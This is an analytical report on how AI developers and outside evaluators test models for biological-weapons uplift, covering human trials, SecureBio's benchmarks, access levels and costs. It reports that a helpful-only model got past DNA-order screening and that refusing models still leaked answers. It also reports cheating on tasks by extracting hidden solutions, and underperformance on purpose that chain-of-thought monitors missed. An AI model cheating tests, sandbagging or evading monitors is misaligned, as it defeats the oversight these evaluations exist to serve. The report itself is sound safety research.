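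Anthropic considered a ratio of 2.8× or less an acceptable level of risk and 5× or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4 fell just within the acceptable range. If each group had nine people, a bad couple of days for one control participant could have changed the result, because a score about 23 points lower would have cut the control average from 25% to 22.5% and raised the ratio for Opus 4 to 2.8×.

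Anthropic's account of the trial doesn't define the ± figures given with the averages. They could be standard deviations (how widely individuals' scores spread around the average), standard errors (how uncertain the average itself is), or margins for a 95% confidence interval. The table gives approximate 95% ranges for the two ratios under each reading, calculated from the published averages for groups of nine. The ranges differ greatly depending on the reading.

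| If ± means | Opus 4 (2.53×) | Sonnet 4 (1.70×) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8× to 3.6× | 1.2× to 2.5× |
| Margin of a 95% interval | 1.4× to 4.4× | 0.9× to 3.0× |
| Standard error | 0.8× to 7.6× | 0.5× to 5.3× |

The range for Opus 4 includes 2.8× however the figures are interpreted, so the trial can't show whether the model is above or below that threshold. Even under the most favourable interpretation, a trial would need roughly 120 people in each group for the range around 2.53× to fall entirely below 2.8×. The range for Sonnet 4 excludes 2.8× only if the figures are standard deviations.

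On the first two readings, though, the trial is good evidence that access to Opus 4 improved the plans, because the gap of 38 points is too big to be due to chance. Every participant, including those with Opus 4, made at least one critical failure, so none of the plans were good enough to work. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that the model helps a lot with this written task than it is for any particular estimate of how much it helps.

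### The decision

Deloitte's involvement ended well before Anthropic decided which safeguards Opus 4 needed. A team inside Anthropic wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and a second internal team criticised it. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive then made the decision. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results, but they had no vote.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, saying it had not established whether the model had crossed the threshold. It released Sonnet 4 under the lower standard. The trial was one of several inputs to Anthropic's assessment. Deloitte's red-teamers, who questioned the models for three days, reported substantially increased risk in parts of the acquisition process with Opus 4. Opus 4 also scored 0.83 on one of the two long virology tasks and 0.72 on the other. Anthropic had set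 0.80 as the score above which it would say a model has the dangerous ability, and 0.50 as the score below which it would rule the danger out.

That was a sensible way to use a noisy result. But Anthropic could also have cited the trial to justify lighter safeguards, since 2.53 is less than 2.8, and neither Deloitte nor anyone else outside the company had a formal way to object.

It's also unclear why 2.8× should be the line. OpenAI had the same difficulty in its own study, where it chose a score of 8 out of 10 as the level for concern, then said that much more research was needed on what level of help would be dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that human-caused outbreaks would be about twice as likely if a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift. That estimate is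 an educated guess about a different kind of trial and can't be applied to Anthropic's written plans.

### Would a bigger trial have helped?

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. It increases with the number of participants and decreases with the variation between them. By the usual standards, a comparison between two groups of nine has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large. With groups of 25, as in OpenAI's study, the difference still has to be about 0.8 standard deviations.

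Small trials are an old problem in this field. Before OpenAI's study, RAND and Gryphon had asked teams to plan a biological attack on paper, some with a model and some with only the internet. Gryphon's Rocco Casagrande said the teams with a model did better on operational planning but not on the science, and he described the result as preliminary because few teams took part (*Rocco Casagrande statement*). Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people that saw no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, and the company concluded that the pilot wasn't strong evidence either way.

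OpenAI's 2024 study was the largest of its kind when it came out. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students. Average completeness rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift".

That summary depends partly on how OpenAI analyzed the results. It compared the groups on five measures, for five tasks and two kinds of participant, which makes fifty comparisons. At the conventional standard, two or three of the fifty would look significant by chance, so OpenAI applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each. It added in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Both analyses are defensible, but the headline mentions only the first.

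OpenAI also questioned whether statistical significance is the right test. Conventional statistics mainly guard against false alarms, but when the question is whether a model could help someone cause a pandemic, missing a real effect may be much worse. I would go further than OpenAI and say that "no significant difference" is close to no finding when the trial could have detected only a huge difference.

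Recruiting more people would have made the result more reliable, but OpenAI gave cost, time and safety as reasons not to. The safety concern was that each study like this teaches its participants more about making biological threats, so OpenAI wanted to keep the group small.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site's harmless tasks avoided that trade-off, which partly explains why its trial could be so much bigger. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received no instruction except safety training and a four-hour lesson in using chatbots, and had to work out which equipment and materials they needed.

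The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Hong and colleagues put the ratio of the first rate to the second at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it was with only the internet.

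The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed, and about 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Outside experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be far harder than anyone expected. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the team's planning formula, it would have needed around 440 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting the doubling.

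Other results from the trial lean towards a modest benefit:

- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. This fell just short of significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant.
- The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.
- When the team pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, it estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

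The team preregistered the main measure but decided on the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the pooled analysis deserves less weight. Active Site reads the trial as giving "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems fair for these novices and mid-2025 models. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

This trial also had a different relationship with the developers. Its grants came from the Frontier Model Forum, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Its registration documents are on Panoplia Laboratories' website, so this is the trial that the Future of Life Institute recorded the Forum as co-funding. Anthropic described itself as a co-sponsor through the Forum. Active Site ran the trial. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. However,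 Hong and colleagues thank staff at six AI and technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for help with design and operations.

An advisory board controlled publication. The Frontier Model Forum had promised in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* that independent experts in biosafety and national security would review the results first and decide whether and when to release them. The board had ten members, including one representative each from the Forum and Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues don't explain how it reached decisions or whether one member could block publication. Still, eight members didn't represent a funder, whereas Anthropic alone decided what to publish about its own trial. The study was not a hard test of the board's independence, because it found no large effect and developers had little reason to suppress that result.

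This approach was slow. The last session was on 22 August 2025 and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. A company deciding whether to release a model next month can't wait half a year.

### What outsiders can check

A few weeks after the release of Opus 4, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the biological tests of eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). They used Anthropic's planning trial as their example of how hard such results are to interpret. Anthropic hadn't published the rubric, so outsiders couldn't tell what a score of 25% or 63% represented. It also hadn't explained where the thresholds came from or whether scores could exceed 100%.

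The control group scored 25%, so if the maximum score is 100%, even perfect plans from the Opus 4 group would have produced a ratio of only 4×. Anthropic's upper threshold, the level it considered a significant additional risk, was 5×. A study can reach that ratio only if its control group scores 20% or less.

Anthropic also gave a second version of that threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. The natural meaning would be the model group's score minus the control group's, but then participants using the model would have needed to score 105%. Ho and Berg suggested that Anthropic might be dividing that difference by the model group's score. If so, the second threshold adds nothing, because a ratio of 5× always gives exactly 0.8. Opus 4's raw uplift would have been about 0.6.

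Some of this secrecy protects the public, because a full rubric for a bioweapons plan would list what a good plan contains. But the range of possible scores, the meaning of ± and the definition of raw uplift wouldn't help an attacker. Ho and Berg concluded that outsiders could do little more than take developers' word for their results, and noted that developers have an incentive to test too little or understate the risk.

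They found that Anthropic reported more tests, in more detail, than any other developer, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear thresholds for individual tests. They also thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3 safeguards, since the existing tests couldn't rule out the danger.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered them directly. It had already said in its system card that some thresholds and results were too sensitive to publish, and that it shared the complete assessment with its outside red-teamers and pre-release testers. In September 2025 it presented the trial again and called text-based trials "imperfect proxies", but it didn't publish the rubric, the range of scores or an explanation of the thresholds. It described the larger laboratory trial as the next step. The success criteria, analysis plan and code for that larger trial were published,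 which is much easier when the tasks are harmless.

### Human trials in 2026

Anthropic still runs human trials, though not for every model. For Claude Opus 4.5, it had already moved to a virology trial aimed at ASL-4, its next safety level, which concerns help to better-equipped attackers such as state programmes. Anthropic continued in this direction with a "Creative Biology Uplift Trial", reported in the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6. In April it reported two uplift trials in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario.

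An online summary of the Mythos Preview card, *Section 2*, reports that people using Mythos Preview in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. Average scores in the summary ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. That is a ratio of about 2.5, almost the same as for Opus 4 a year earlier, but the two ratios can't be compared because the tasks and rubrics were different.

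Anthropic then skipped the human trial for Opus 4.7. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July, it justified its safeguards partly by judging that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. OpenAI still relies on benchmarks for its biological ratings.

Novice trials may have declined partly because their results can no longer change a decision. Anthropic already treats Opus 5 as able to help people make known weapons, and OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since the summer of 2025. A trial showing that novices benefit would only confirm the need for safeguards that are already in place. The open question is whether a model can help experts create new weapons. Testing that with people would require scarce specialists and a task whose successful answers would be dangerous to write down.

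## How an outside evaluator tests a model before release

A trial with human participants can take half a year, but a developer with a nearly finished model usually wants an outside opinion within days or weeks. Evaluators therefore do most of the work in advance. They bring question sets and computer tasks that they have already run on other models, along with experts' scores for comparison. Their scientists then spend some hours questioning the new model.

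### Six working days with GPT-5.5

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for six working days, from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally screen biological requests, but both checkpoints kept the refusals they had learned in training. SecureBio ran its benchmarks on the newer checkpoint, and its scientists put questions to both.

Four of the benchmarks test knowledge. In the Virology Capabilities Test, each of the 322 questions describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements about it. The test-taker gets credit only for picking every true statement and no false ones, so a random guess is right about one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,000 with ten. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any of them. SecureBio had previously seen only one model, Google's Gemini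 3.1 Pro, outscore all 36.

SecureBio's three private tests cover different subjects. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers a few viruses that an expert panel considered especially open to misuse. World Class Bio has 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The table shows SecureBio's scores for GPT-5.5 and two later OpenAI models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI published the score of whichever version did best.

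| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | 53.5% | 57.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | 60.0% | Not in the system card |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 68.4% | 65.9% |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | 68.3% | 61.6%, later corrected to 59.2% |

GPT-5.5 also scored higher than every human expert on the private tests, except one specialist who had answered only two World Class Bio questions. SecureBio often gives each expert only part of a test, so the model and the experts didn't always answer the same questions. This makes the comparison slightly imprecise, but it can hardly explain a 30-point gap in virology.

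SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's virology score as 52.0% ± 0.3%. It asked the model each question at least ten times, and the small margin probably reflects how much the score varied between runs. The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. If the 322 questions are a sample of all the virology questions SecureBio could have written, the standard error is about 2.8 points. A model that scored two points lower than GPT-5.5 may therefore know just as much virology.

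The two agentic benchmarks gave the model software tools and a task to complete. ABC-Bench has three tasks: designing DNA fragments that assemble correctly, getting sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot. The benchmark's developers checked the robot task by running code from an earlier OpenAI model on a real robot. GPT-5.5 matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on all three tasks and outscored the median expert, but it set no records. It reasoned well about the biology but sometimes lost marks for badly indented Python. On ABLE, which breaks a protein-design project into nine tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as other leading models when it did not refuse.

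Three scientists with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience then spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the checkpoints to find out which risky questions the model would answer and how much it knew. One of them gave it a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed experiments that largely matched a follow-up study it couldn't have looked up, because the study hadn't been published. Another time, it misread a published paper and defended its mistake until the scientist pointed it out.

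The model usually gave high-level direction and withheld practical detail. SecureBio thought that withholding the detail probably limited the model's help to novices, but that the direction might still help experienced people, who can fill in the detail themselves. SecureBio didn't systematically test whether a determined user could get past the model's refusals, although harmless-sounding framings sometimes weakened them.

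### Refusals that still contained answers

GPT-5.5 almost never refused on the knowledge tests but often refused on the agentic ones. It refused, wholly or partly, in 23% of its attempts at the screening task, though in most of those it still submitted a partly correct answer. On ABLE's planning task, it stated a refusal in every run but still earned marks.

The model typically declined and offered a safer alternative, then worked on the alternative in such detail that much of the work also applied to the original request. In some runs it refused but kept using its software tools and completed the task. The scientists also occasionally found useful information in its redirected answers. A developer that measures safety by counting refusals would record these responses as successes.

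They also complicate the scoring. Suppose a model answers a share *c* of all the questions correctly and refuses a share *r*. An evaluator can report:

- *c*, which treats refusals as wrong answers;
- *c* / (1 − *r*), which leaves the refused questions out;
- *c* + *r*, which treats refusals as right answers and gives an upper limit.

OpenAI gives two scores for Astra on the virology test, 55.8% if refusals count as wrong and 63.1% if they count as correct. Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions and answered about 60.2% of the rest correctly. That is more than two points above SecureBio's score, which also excludes refusals. The two organisations may have used different checkpoints or different software around the model.

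All three formulas assume that a refusal contains no answer. To correct the ABLE scores, SecureBio dropped every run that contained a refusal, including runs that had earned marks, and had too few left to draw firm conclusions. Leaving out refusals can also inflate a model's score. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test, but it had refused more than 90% of the questions, and the few it answered may have been the easier ones.

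### What the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol added

For the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment, OpenAI supplied a helpful-only version and a launch candidate, a checkpoint close to the one it intended to release, both with filters off. The two differed most clearly on the screening task. The launch candidate refused the task outright, so its result did not measure its ability. The helpful-only version set a new record and, in most attempts, found a way past one commercial screening program. SecureBio noted that the method was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker to use.

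Testing only the launch candidate would have left that ability unmeasured. Refusals stop protecting the public if a user finds a jailbreak, or if a thief copies the model and trains them out. A developer that has tested only the safeguarded version then doesn't know what the model can do without refusals.

The helpful-only version also let the scientists learn more from conversations with the model. Two of the three had struggled to find the limits of GPT-5.5's knowledge in their own fields because it kept refusing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio could conclude that the model gave "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, although people still had to supply judgement. OpenAI added that those who might benefit included laboratory scientists with little computing experience.

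A helpful-only version matters less for the knowledge tests, where the launch candidate had already set records on three of the four. It also isn't always stronger. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's helpful-only version did slightly worse than the ordinary one at predicting how mutations affect a human protein, so it makes sense to test both.

An evaluator can measure a model's safeguards only when they are switched on. SecureBio ran BioTIER, its test of which prompts a model refuses, on GPT-5.5 with the filters off. The model refused fewer dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4 had with its filters on, and SecureBio rightly drew no conclusion from that. It later ran the test on the released version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse over 90%. This was probably the most worrying result of the assessment, and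 it came too late to influence the initial release.

### Later models

SecureBio later assessed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave it a slightly wider choice of versions: a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two versions with safeguards. The helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra scored 0.728 on a harder form of the screening task, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.726. It also produced the first response SecureBio had seen earn full marks, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the approach would be efficient or reliable in practice.

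Outsiders know less about how SecureBio did this work. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the dates of access or the hours of expert questioning, and SecureBio doesn't appear to have published a separate report on Astra.

The scores are also harder to compare from one model to the next. ReproBAIT, a newer SecureBio benchmark, measures whether an agent can rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper about it. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average, and OpenAI reported 85% for the helpful-only version. The Astra card lists 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 83% for Astra's helpful-only version, both on the same six tasks. Astra scored 14 points higher on those tasks, but a reader who compared its 83% with the 85% in the earlier card would think it was slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

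### How access affects the findings

Time is the simplest constraint on an outside evaluator. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run the tests they already have but can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. With more time, SecureBio might have been able to reword the ABLE tasks that GPT-5.5 refused, or ask for a version of the model that would answer them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

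Anthropic, like OpenAI, has given evaluators short testing windows. Apollo Research and the British AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer windows take up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change so much during a month of testing that the evaluator describes a version nobody will use.

Even with a short window, the checkpoint an evaluator tests may differ from the model that is released. SecureBio scored its GPT-5.5 checkpoint at 53.2% on World Class Bio in April, but OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 lists GPT-5.5 at 59.7%. Excluding the 4.9% of questions that the checkpoint refused would raise its score to about 56%, which leaves nearly four points unexplained. OpenAI may have trained the model further, or SecureBio may have set up the later test differently. In either case, someone relying on the April figure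 would have slightly underestimated the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that its checkpoint was representative of the launch version.

Query limits restrict how precise a result can be. Ten attempts at each virology question come to 3,220 responses, and SecureBio ran each ABLE task on GPT-5.5 at least 20 times. SecureBio doesn't mention a quota, but a tight one would have forced it to do fewer runs and accept wider margins of error. A developer could ease the problem by showing evaluators the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator who can see that the model gives the right answer a 40% chance doesn't have to estimate that figure by asking repeatedly.

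Every question passes through the developer's servers because the evaluator never receives the model itself. If the developer logs the questions, private test material could reach the people who train its next model. SecureBio's published principles forbid developers to train on its tests but set no deadline for deleting the logs. The evaluator must also safely store the dangerous answers it collects.

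Finally, it helps evaluators to know how the model reasons and what the developer has already found. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software work (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave it the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering), a helpful-only version of the model, and reports of incidents inside the company.

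METR found that the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the longest task the model could complete half the time at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. SecureBio's agentic benchmarks also give a model code and tools, so models may be able to cheat on them too. SecureBio doesn't discuss cheating in its public summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment.

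Deliberate underperformance would be even harder to catch. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests and found that it could do so without the company's chain-of-thought monitors detecting it. Testing a helpful-only version wouldn't solve this, because the model would be hiding its ability without refusing anything. Evaluators could look for signs of concealment in the model's internal activity, but Charnock and colleagues found no case of a developer giving outsiders that access to a closed model.

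### Grading the two engagements

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels:

- At Access Level 1, evaluators can question the model in several versions and learn the basics about its training and safeguards.
- Access Level 2 adds the ability to retrain the model on the evaluator's own data, see word probabilities and see how the filters respond.
- Access Level 3 opens up the model's internal workings and the full reports of the developer's own tests.

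The table compares SecureBio's two engagements with the main requirements of Level 1.

| Level 1 requirement | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Several checkpoints | Yes, two | Yes |
| Filters switched off | Yes | Yes |
| Helpful-only version | No | Yes |
| Raw chain of thought | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; METR had it |
| Basic information about training, safeguards and internal tests | Not mentioned | OpenAI advised on getting the best performance |
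| At least 20 business days | No, six | Not given in SecureBio's summary |

The GPT-5.5 assessment falls short of Level 1, mainly because SecureBio had no helpful-only version and a short testing window. The GPT-5.6 Sol assessment meets the requirements for model versions but can't be graded as a whole without the dates. SecureBio does not report having any of the additional model access in Level 2 for either assessment, though Charnock and colleagues consider that access "clearly within reach" for developers. Time was still short later in the year, when SecureBio had at most 16 working days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

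The levels are one group's reading of the European code, which is vague about what access is appropriate. Each level also combines aspects of access that a developer can grant separately, and Charnock and colleagues accept that a company might grant much of one and little of another. For biology, ten days with a helpful-only version would probably be more useful than twenty days with a model that refuses the important tasks.

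Developers can reasonably be cautious about sharing a helpful-only model, because it is what an attacker would want. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and recording what they do. OpenAI was willing to supply helpful-only versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, which suggests that it considers the risk manageable.

### Keeping a benchmark usable

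A supplier that licenses the same test to several developers, as SecureBio does, has to stop them from training on it. If one did, its models' scores would rise without a matching rise in ability, and the others would be paying for a test that no longer allowed a fair comparison.

According to its published principles, SecureBio doesn't give developers the answers or scoring details for private tests that it runs itself. It reports overall scores so that a developer can't see which questions its model got wrong and train on those. Under the same principles, its contracts ban training on any part of the tests. It also places canary strings (distinctive pieces of text) in its files and checks whether its tasks have leaked publicly.

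The evaluator keeps some questions, called a holdout set, to itself. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the held-out ones, it may have been trained on the shared questions. The check works best for large leaks. Suppose SecureBio held back 100 questions as difficult as the 322 in the virology test. For a model scoring around 55%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 11 points, so a developer that had trained on a few dozen questions might go undetected.

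A developer that runs a licensed test in-house has to be able to score it. OpenAI scores its own models on the Virology Capabilities Test, so it presumably has the answers, and SecureBio relies on the contract and the holdout set to protect the test. In-house testing also makes scores harder to compare. OpenAI used 350 SecureBio questions for GPT-5.6 and 322 for Astra. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, a 2025 comparison of system cards, found that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 reporting criteria for its version of the virology test.

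SecureBio has a second version of the virology test. Astra scored 57.7% on it and 57.8% on the original. If most of the questions in the second version are new and equally difficult, the similar scores are evidence that Astra hadn't learned the old answers, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the card how the versions differ.

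## What the work costs

SecureBio licenses its tests to several developers, but neither SecureBio nor its customers have published the fee. No contract price between a developer and a supplier of biological risk work seems to be public, nor does any supplier's full price list. OpenAI treats its contract terms as confidential, so its suppliers probably couldn't disclose their prices.

Governments buy similar work, often from the same firms, and usually publish what they agree to pay. Charities publish some of their grants, and OpenAI advertises a cash prize for breaking its biological safeguards. These figures mean different things. A price is what a buyer agreed to pay for a particular job. A ceiling or budget is the most a buyer plans to spend, and the buyer may spend far less. A grant may cover only part of the cost of the work it supports.

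### What the British government paid

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, buys through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In January 2024 DSIT placed its first orders for biology tests without inviting bids. It hired Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, for the benchmarks and FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit that builds AI for science, for the tests of models that use software tools.

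Later contracts were awarded competitively. Deloitte beat three other bidders for a contract to write a suite of benchmarks, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). Imperial College Projects, a subsidiary of Imperial College London, won the contract for the laboratory trial described in DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024). Deloitte then won a broader contract, described in DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), to write questions and rubrics, supply experts to sit the tests and grade answers, and support biological uplift studies. The table gives the prices of these contracts and some for related work.

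| Work | Supplier | Price | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology benchmarks, two months | Ginkgo Bioworks | £289,800 | DSIT (2024) |
| Biology tests of models that use tools, two months | FutureHouse | £235,084 | DSIT (2024) |
| Chemistry benchmarks, three months | Signature Science | £148,897 | DSIT (2024) |
| Suite of biology benchmarks | Deloitte | £400,000 | DSIT (2024) |
| Laboratory uplift trial | Imperial College Projects | £210,281 | DSIT (2024) |
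| Questions, grading and uplift support, chemistry and biology | Deloitte | £950,000 | DSIT (2025) |
| Participants for one uplift study, seven weeks | Prolific | £220,000 | DSIT (2024) |
| Participants for several uplift studies, one year | Prolific | £1 million | DSIT (2025) |
| Participants for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 others | Prolific | £5 million | DSIT (2025) |
| Series of uplift studies on hacking, nine months | RAND Europe | £692,955 | DSIT (2025) |

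Ginkgo's price works out at about £34,000 a week and FutureHouse's at about £29,000. Signature Science's was about £12,000 a week, even after DSIT extended the job and raised the price by 8%. Its work was in chemistry, judging by the title of DSIT's *Automated benchmarking and red line knowledge identification (Chem)* (2024). DSIT doesn't publish team sizes, so a high weekly price could mean more expensive experts or more of them.

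Laboratory work doesn't always cost more than writing questions. Imperial had to help design and run a randomised trial in which people with varying expertise attempted a biology task with help from Google searches, a leading model or a human expert. It charged less for this than Ginkgo did for benchmarks. But DSIT doesn't give the number of participants, and a small trial would explain much of the low price. DSIT expected about 9% of the 2025 Deloitte contract, or £85,500, to go to a subcontractor for laboratory studies.

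Prolific recruits people for paid research studies, and its largest contract gives a rough price for their time. The 20 or so uplift studies average 200 people for four hours each, or about 16,000 hours in total. The other studies, on how models affect people, mostly involve about 1,000 participants for 10 to 90 minutes and add between 3,300 and 60,000 hours. If the institute spends the whole £5 million, it will pay roughly £65 to £260 per participant-hour, including recruitment and the online platform. DSIT doesn't mention biology in any of the three Prolific notices, and people with laboratory training would probably want higher pay.

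### American and European contracts

CAISI, the American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), NIST sought firms that could supply such work "on an as needed basis" for one year, with four optional years after that. NIST called the work a new requirement with no existing contractor.

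In August 2025 NIST picked Battelle, a large research contractor, along with Deloitte, Frontier Design, SecureBio and Signature Science. All but Battelle have also worked on biological risk for developers. The five signed basic ordering agreements, which settle terms in advance without committing the government to buy anything. The ceiling is $3 million.

The five firms probably share one $3 million ceiling. NIST gives that figure as the total, and Signature Science (2025) also describes orders under a single $3 million ceiling. But Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, a page on a commercial site that tracks federal contracts, lists the full amount against SecureBio's agreement alone, so each firm may have its own ceiling. If the five do share one and NIST spends the full amount evenly over five years, the group will get $600,000 a year.

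The same page lists one order for SecureBio, worth $331,800 and received on 17 October 2025. This is the closest thing to a public price for SecureBio's services, but Federal Compass doesn't describe the work, so the order doesn't show a price per benchmark or per model tested.

The public figure for Europe is the budget for the EU AI Office's safety tender, which the EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* put at €9.08 million across six lots. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed €1.8 million for the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The winning bid may have been lower.

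FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it had won that lot with SecureBio and SaferAI. The consortium has three subcontractors and three years to do the work, so an even split of the full budget would give each of the six organisations about €100,000 a year. SecureBio (2026) expects to supply existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones, and measure how human experts score on them. Its share is probably larger than an even split, but the lot still can't pay for many specialists.

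### Grants and question-writers

Charities have paid for some of the work that makes SecureBio's tests useful to developers. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $37,000 for a study of how well experts working as a group do on the virology test, according to its *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* lists a further $18,550 for a public dashboard of models' biology scores.

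These sums are small compared with the $4 million over three years that Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio for general support. Mueller and Donoughe report a new multi-year grant from the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, but do not give the amount. They also report several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, so some of SecureBio's grant money comes from developers.

SecureBio's tax returns should eventually show how its grants compare with its fees, because American charities have to file public returns that separate donations from income earned by providing services. Charities don't have to break that income down by customer, and the return for 2026 could arrive as late as November 2027.

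The scientists who write the questions are paid per question. In recruitment terms for a project that looks like an early stage of the virology test, SecureBio required at least a year of graduate-level laboratory research and at least one question, and paid nothing for unfinished ones. The terms didn't state the rate per question, but SecureBio offered $200 for referring a specialist who went on to write at least five accepted questions. If the specialist wrote exactly five, the referral fee added $40 to the cost of each question, on top of the writer's pay.

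SecureBio also told those contributors that donations and partnerships funded the project and that it didn't intend to make money from the results. It later began licensing its tests to developers. A nonprofit can charge fees without making a profit, but a virologist might ask for more money when the eventual customer is an AI company.

### A price for breaking the safeguards

The clearest price a developer has published for biological work is OpenAI's bounty for universal jailbreaks. In July 2025 the company offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got a model to answer all ten of OpenAI's chemical and biological test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) repeated both offers in August.

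OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered a top prize of $25,000, this time for five questions on biological safety. heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* reported a testing period of 28 April to 27 July. Before testing ended, OpenAI (2026) doubled the prize to $50,000 and made the bounty a permanent private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models. OpenAI may choose to give smaller awards for partial successes. The non-disclosure agreement covers participants' prompts, findings and communications, and the model's answers.

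The bounty pays participants only if they find a failure of the safeguards. OpenAI has a rule that payment to outside assessors never depends on what they find, which is meant to stop them from softening their findings to please the customer. A bounty instead gives participants an incentive to find problems.

Few people may think the prize worth the effort. Suppose a skilled red-teamer normally earns $100 an hour and sees a 10% chance of winning. The expected reward from a $25,000 prize would cover 25 hours of work, and from a $50,000 prize, 50 hours. An unclaimed prize could therefore mean that the safeguards are strong, or that the best people had better-paid work. Outsiders would need to know how many people tried, and for how long, to tell which.

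### Forms of payment

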